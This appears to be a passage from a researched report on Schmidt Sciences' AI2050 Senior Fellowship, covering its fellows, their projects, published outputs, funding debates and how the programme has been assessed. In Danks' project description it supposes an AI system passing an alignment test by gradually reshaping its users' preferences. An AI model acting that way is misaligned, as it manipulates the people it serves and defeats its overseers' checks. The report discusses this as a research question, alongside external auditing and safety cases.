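Fifteen of the 28 identified fellows work mainly in computer science or machine learning. Brynjolfsson, Autor and Mullainathan are economists, Tasioulas and Danks are philosophers, and Hadfield trained in both economics and law. Chibale and Aspuru-Guzik are chemists, Ho and Ganguli come from physics, and Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist. Dinkins is the only artist, and Rees heads a company, Limn. Oxford Sparks lists political science among the fields of the programme's network, but Hadfield, who holds a chair in government and policy, is the closest to a political scientist among these 28.

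A project's aim often doesn't match the fellow's discipline. Only two of the three economists have projects about the economy, and the computer scientists' projects fall into three of the six categories.

Eighteen of the 28 work at institutions in the United States, three in Britain, three in Canada and one each in South Africa, France and Germany. The remaining fellow, Rees, works at a company. Bach and Schölkopf are the first Senior Fellows based in continental Europe. No identified Senior Fellow works at an institution in Asia or Latin America.

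### The 2026 projects

Bach, a research director at Inria, France's national institute for computing research, wants to establish when an AI system's actions are justified, which becomes a practical question once the system uses tools, plans experiments or makes recommendations. According to ELLIS, he will build an auditing layer outside the system that compares its behaviour, both observed and in controlled tests, with explicit safety constraints. The audit has three possible findings: the evidence supports the action, the system needs more information, or it should defer. Because the check is external, it does not have to rely on the system's explanation of its actions. Its main weakness is that people have to write the constraints, and an action could satisfy all of them and still cause harm that nobody foresaw.

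Schölkopf studies the difference between recognising a pattern and knowing what an intervention would do. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one, and a model trained only on static records may be unable to tell prediction from causation. He wants AI to learn by observing, acting and experimenting. He plans to combine transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with causal representation learning, which tries to identify the underlying variables in raw data and how they affect one another. The resulting models should be able to simulate an action before anyone takes it. That would help a scientist choose an experiment and might help an auditor like Bach's predict harm, but it would also make AI more capable in general.

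Danks questions an assumption behind much work on alignment, that human values stay fixed while engineers fit AI to them. The UVA School of Data Science describes a feedback loop in which people shape AI, AI influences people and both change over time. If a test of alignment compares a system's behaviour with its users' preferences, a system could pass by gradually changing those preferences. Danks plans to study this loop and produce guidance for designing and governing AI so that it benefits people by their later values as well as their present ones. He will also need a way to distinguish changes in values that people have reason to welcome from those that merely suit the system, which an account of how values change will not provide by itself.

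### Breadth or concentration on severe risks

Schmidt Sciences regards this broad range of projects as a sample of the work needed to answer its motivating question. There are some good reasons for the breadth. If AI caused no catastrophe but left most people poorer, it would not have been "hugely beneficial", and nobody knows yet which of the ten problems will be the hardest. The problems also depend on one another. An engineer who can make a system follow a set of values still needs people like Choi and Danks to ask whose values they are and whether the system is changing them. Eric Schmidt is more optimistic. In the funder's 2025 announcement, which the Simons Foundation quotes, he calls AI "underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit humanity.

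People who favour concentrating on severe risks can reply that the ten problems are not equally urgent. Society can correct a bad labour policy after a few years, but it might be unable to regain control of a very capable system, and losing control could wipe out the gains from everything else on the list. They can also argue that an extra million dollars does more where money is scarce. Leech and colleagues judged that problems 1 and 4 were already the best funded, and ten of the 21 projects, those in general methods and in science and health, roughly correspond to those two. None of the 21 mainly aims to prevent races between countries or companies.

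This objection is strongest against work on general methods, because companies have their own reasons to pay for progress there and success may add to the risk. It is weaker against Chibale's work, because African laboratories have fewer sources of money, and against research on human rights or values, which has little commercial appeal. A fund limited to safety might also define safety too narrowly. Russell's project relies on research into programming languages, and a reviewer looking for familiar safety methods could have passed over it.

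Schmidt Sciences also funds safety outside the senior fellowship. The Early Career Fellows include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced a separate $10 million for AI safety research, more than the roughly $6 million that the six safety projects would have cost at $1 million each. The money went to 27 projects, according to the encyclopedia article *Schmidt Sciences*, an average of about $370,000 each. The recipients included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter.

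Two calls for proposals followed in 2026. One offered up to $1 million for focused studies and from $1 million to more than $5 million for larger collaborations, according to Griffin (2026), *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*. The other offered up to $1 million for research on safety where many AI systems interact, according to Granted AI's *Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellowships for Beneficial AI Research*. Safety researchers could apply directly, without waiting for an AI2050 nomination, and the largest grants were several times the size of a Senior Fellowship.

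This separate money makes the fellowship's breadth easier to defend, since a Senior award to an economist or a chemist need not reduce the funder's spending on safety research. It is less likely to support governance research, because Griffin describes the larger call as support for the technical foundations of safety, which would not obviously include work on treaties or on races between developers.

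## What the fellows have produced and how the programme has been judged

The work Senior Fellows have published so far is much narrower than the aims of their projects, which is to be expected after less than five years. Some of it is directly relevant to the hard problems, but it is harder to establish how much of it would exist without the award.

### Russell's alternative to deep learning

Stuart Russell, with Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung at Berkeley, set out to build general-purpose AI using probabilistic programming instead of the large neural networks behind today's leading systems. Those networks learn from vast amounts of data, and nobody can explain in detail how they reach an answer. A probabilistic program describes how some part of the world works, including its chance events, and an inference algorithm works backwards from an observation to its likely causes. People can read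 the program to see the system's assumptions. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, could set limits on what the system will do. Russell told Schmidt Sciences that the goal was to show that this approach is "both powerful and safe", and to draw effort away from the "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" of the big technology firms.

Schmidt Sciences lists five papers from the project, three from 2023 and two from 2024. *SMCP3*, on sequential Monte Carlo with probabilistic programs, is the closest to the original plan. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps many weighted guesses about the state of the world and adjusts them as evidence arrives, so improving it could help a probabilistic program reason efficiently. Another paper applies diffusion, a technique used in image generators, to writing programs. Two more cover coordination between agents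 and the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

The fifth paper reports evidence that a chess-playing neural network had learned to look ahead. The finding is awkward for a project meant to replace black boxes, because it suggests that training alone can produce some of the planning that Russell wants engineers to design explicitly. It also suggests that researchers can detect such planning inside a network, which is useful for safety under either approach. None of the five titles refers to a general-purpose system or a proof that one is safe, and the big firms have not changed their approach.

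Roger Grosse's project on safety cases began later, and Schmidt Sciences lists no publications from it. This is weak evidence that there are none, because Schmidt Sciences lists only an interview for Gillian Hadfield, even though her group has published a paper with AI2050 support. Grosse is also on the Alignment Team at the AI company Anthropic, which has its own reasons to want better safety cases, so if the algorithms appear, it may be hard to tell which of his two posts made them possible.

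### Hadfield and the rules nobody writes down

Hadfield thinks groups constantly settle and revise what is acceptable, so an AI that joins one will have to learn its rules as a newcomer does. In her view, developers are wrong to treat human values as a fixed list they can put into a machine. Part of the project is fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders resolve disputes. The researchers asked people whether they would help to enforce a ruling, such as a payment of three goats for one stolen. Hadfield told Schmidt Sciences in 2024 that people felt less obliged to help if the elders had broken the rule that they announce the meeting in all the villages.

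*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same ability in machines. Hadfield was one of its two supervising authors. A newcomer controlled by an AI model enters a simulated café, shop or post office with two errands to run. The other agents follow a hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or reserving a door for one social group. Anyone can break the rule, but a red X visible to all then marks the offender. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot succeed by recalling ordinary manners. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. It then runs errands in new episodes, guided by its final belief about what the rule is, and succeeds only if it completes both errands without breaking the rule.

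Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of episodes set in the place where it had learned the rule and 51.3% of those in an unfamiliar one. In familiar places, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of episodes and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the errands, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of episodes when the researchers told it the rule, so neither the errands nor obedience was the obstacle.

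The models' main weakness was in learning from other agents. Their beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after they had watched agents comply. In one run GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that nobody may move within six cells of a member of another group. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without punishment, and revised it only after it was itself penalised. A care robot with this weakness would have to offend people before it learned which behaviour to avoid.

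People reached 88%, but Li and colleagues report only the best human performance on each rule. Their 50 participants each tried two of 25 rules, or about four attempts per rule, so a typical person probably scored lower. The simulation also leaves out much of what makes real norms difficult, since its rules never change, punishment is immediate and public, and the other agents follow scripts. Developers have released newer models since the experiment.

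Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability into a small open model with about four billion parameters. The best method raised the model's success rate on unfamiliar rules from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour. This fits Hadfield's earlier argument that developers cannot simply add an understanding of norms by fine-tuning a model after its main training, but it is weak evidence about much larger models.

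### Autor on expertise and wages

David Autor's paper, *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), is about an older wave of automation. When computers took over routine work, pay rose in some of the affected occupations and fell in others, a pattern that standard models do not easily explain. Autor and Thompson argue that the outcome depends on which tasks are left for workers, who must be able to do all of them. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. If it takes over the hard ones, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

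Two kinds of clerk illustrate the argument. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that required judgement. Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Computers took over the more skilled tasks of inventory clerks, such as working out prices, and left them with counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million.

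To test the theory across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the words in official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of a job. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and tends to appear in one subject, as "elasticity" does in economics. Simple words such as "mop" can also be rare, so they corrected for this with a list of 3,000 words that young schoolchildren know. They then matched tasks by meaning across the two years to find which had disappeared or been added.

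An increase in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with wages about 1.8% higher and employment about 5% lower, relative to other occupations. Both effects are in the predicted direction, but expertise explains only a small part of the differences in wage growth. The measure also works badly for managers, whose tasks are described in vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

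Autor and Thompson next asked whether automation had caused these changes. For each occupation, they calculated how the required expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished, and used this to predict changes in wages and employment over the next four decades. The prediction worked for wages, but it worked for employment only when they dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They had a reason to drop these, since the theory assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that no machine can do. The theory therefore would not apply to an occupation if AI could take over all its tasks. The data also end in 2018, before the present language models.

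### Chibale and drugs for African patients

The HIV drug efavirenz illustrates Kelly Chibale's case for developing drugs in Africa. Many people of African descent have a slow-working variant of the enzyme that breaks down the drug, so a dose set for European patients can be toxic for them. Doctors discovered this only in the clinic. Chibale told Schmidt Sciences that his group uses AI to look for such variants in advance, for drugs against tuberculosis and malaria. The group then includes the variants in mathematical models that predict a safe human dose before the first clinical trial.

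Schmidt Sciences lists two papers from the project, both from 2024. One, in *ACS Medicinal Chemistry Letters*, covers the use of AI tools at an African drug discovery centre and their prospective validation, which compares predictions with later experiments. The other, in *Nature*, argues that Africans should lead the work of tailoring drugs for Africa. In the interview, Chibale gives no figures for how many variants the group has found or how accurate its predicted doses are.

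The award has also paid for training. Ersilia's *Welcome to the AI2050 Program* describes a short introductory session in May 2024 and four-day workshops in Accra and Nairobi. Ersilia is an open-source initiative that works with H3D, the drug discovery centre Chibale founded in Cape Town. The University of Cape Town's *Empowering Africa's Future* confirms that the fellowship supported a workshop. It attributes ZairaChem, a tool that automates the training of predictive models, to the collaboration with Ersilia and not to the award.

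Lack of data may be the main constraint. Africa has about 15% of the world's people and more than 20% of its disease, by Chibale's figures, but only 3% to 4% of clinical trials. AI can partly make up for missing trials, but it needs some African data to learn from. *The Role of AI in Drug Discovery in Africa* (Chibale, 2026) lists scarce data among the obstacles, along with scepticism about AI and fears of job losses.

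### What an acknowledgement proves

An acknowledgement in a paper is good evidence that a programme supported at least one author, but it rarely shows how much of the work the programme funded, and it cannot show that the work depended on that funding. In *Expertise*, Autor names the AI2050 Fellowship as one of five sources of support. The others are the Hewlett, NOMIS and Smith Richardson foundations and a Google visiting-fellows programme on technology and society, the field that Manyika led at Google in 2022.

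The dates further weaken the case for crediting AI2050. Autor and Thompson (2024) presented the argument in a Rotterdam lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, on 29 August 2024, more than three months before Schmidt Sciences announced the award. The fellowship may still have helped them finish the paper. They used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, to sort tasks into routine and non-routine, so they did at least that part of the analysis after the announcement.

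Li and colleagues thank the AI2050 programme in their acknowledgements and give a grant number, but do not mention the Senior Fellowship. Hadfield is the only AI2050 fellow among the five authors, so the grant is very probably hers. However, its number begins with "G-25". If that refers to 2025, the money may have come from a later grant rather than Hadfield's original 2023 award.

Other papers are harder to link to the Senior Fellowship. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (2026) acknowledges both an AI2050 grant and a separate Early Career Fellowship. *NSF-SciFy* (2025) was funded by an AI2050 grant, the National Science Foundation, and American defence and intelligence agencies. Neither acknowledgement says that a Senior Fellow held the AI2050 grant, so neither paper should be credited to the senior awards. *Scientific reasoning does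 not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) identifies Philip Torr as a Senior Fellow, but lists his funders as a British government research fellowship and "the Schmidt Science Foundation". *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, thanks Grosse for comments, but its Schmidt money came from a different grant, SAFE-AI. A search for papers that mention both Schmidt Sciences and a fellow's name would therefore overstate what the fellowship has produced.

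Schmidt Sciences says that Senior Fellows' projects are often hard to fund elsewhere. This is most plausible for Hadfield, who is working with an anthropologist and a primatologist on a question about AI, because few grant committees are set up to judge that combination. Russell's project also fits, because companies that have invested heavily in deep learning have little reason to pay for a rival to it. Chibale is a mixed case. The Gates Foundation and the British charity LifeArc had already committed $7.2 million to a related programme of African drug discovery, but they might not have paid for AI workshops. The claim is least convincing for Autor, who has four other funders.

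In their interviews with Schmidt Sciences, Russell, Chibale and Hadfield describe their work and its purpose, but none of them says that another funder had refused the project or that it depended on the award. Schmidt Sciences published the interviews and had good reason to include such a statement. The University of Cape Town comes closer to saying so when it writes that the fellowship "enables" the collaboration between H3D and Ersilia to pursue its aims, but as Chibale's employer it also benefits from the award. A record of rejected applications to other funders would be stronger evidence that the work depended on the fellowship.

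### Assessments from outside and from the funder

Kyle Wiggers assessed the programme in a February 2022 VentureBeat article about industry's influence on academic AI research, before the fellows had produced anything. According to two studies he cited, the share of AI research with corporate ties, through funding or affiliation, had doubled to 79% in a decade, and Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had hired 52 tenure-track AI professors between 2004 and 2018. Wiggers worried that companies would favour projects that need enormous computing power and neglect values such as justice and inclusion. He called funds like AI2050 "a start", but thought it would take far more money to put academic research on an equal footing with industry.

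He was right about the scale. The Schmidts' total commitment of $125 million is an eighth of the $1 billion that, as Wiggers noted, Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. It is also less than the $220 million that the National Science Foundation had set aside for 11 new AI institutes. The difference shows in the fellows' work. Li and colleagues, for example, trained their small model on four graphics processors. However, AI2050 never promised to close this gap, and academics can do valuable work without closing it. Testing other people's models, as Li and colleagues did, costs much less than building them, and companies have less incentive than academics to publicise the failures.

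Wiggers also observed that universities are themselves unequal, with computing power concentrated in the elite ones. AI2050 has probably done little about this, since most of its Senior Fellows work at elite universities.

Later press coverage has mostly reached the public through the fellows' own institutions. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Schmidt Sciences Announces Its Newest Cohort Of 25 AI Fellows* (2024) drew attention to a Forbes report that included Autor, who co-directs the initiative. MIT News quoted a description of the programme's aims from Michael T. Nietzel's Forbes article on the 2025 cohort. Universities publicise such coverage because the awards reflect well on them, and neither notice assesses what earlier fellows had achieved.

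Schmidt Sciences gives its own account in its first impact report, the *2025 Impact Report*, which covers all of its programmes. It describes the report as a "snapshot", "not a comprehensive accounting", and centres it on grantees' stories. Such stories can show what a good outcome looks like, but a funder that picks them will naturally leave out projects that failed or would have succeeded without its support. The introductions by the Schmidts and Stuart Feldman cite no outside evaluation of AI2050.

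With the report, Schmidt Sciences published a selection of its grantees' work, including nine items from late 2025 labelled AI2050. All nine appeared at computing conferences or as preprints, although the programme also funds work outside computing. The label covers both tracks, so the selection provides little information about the senior awards.
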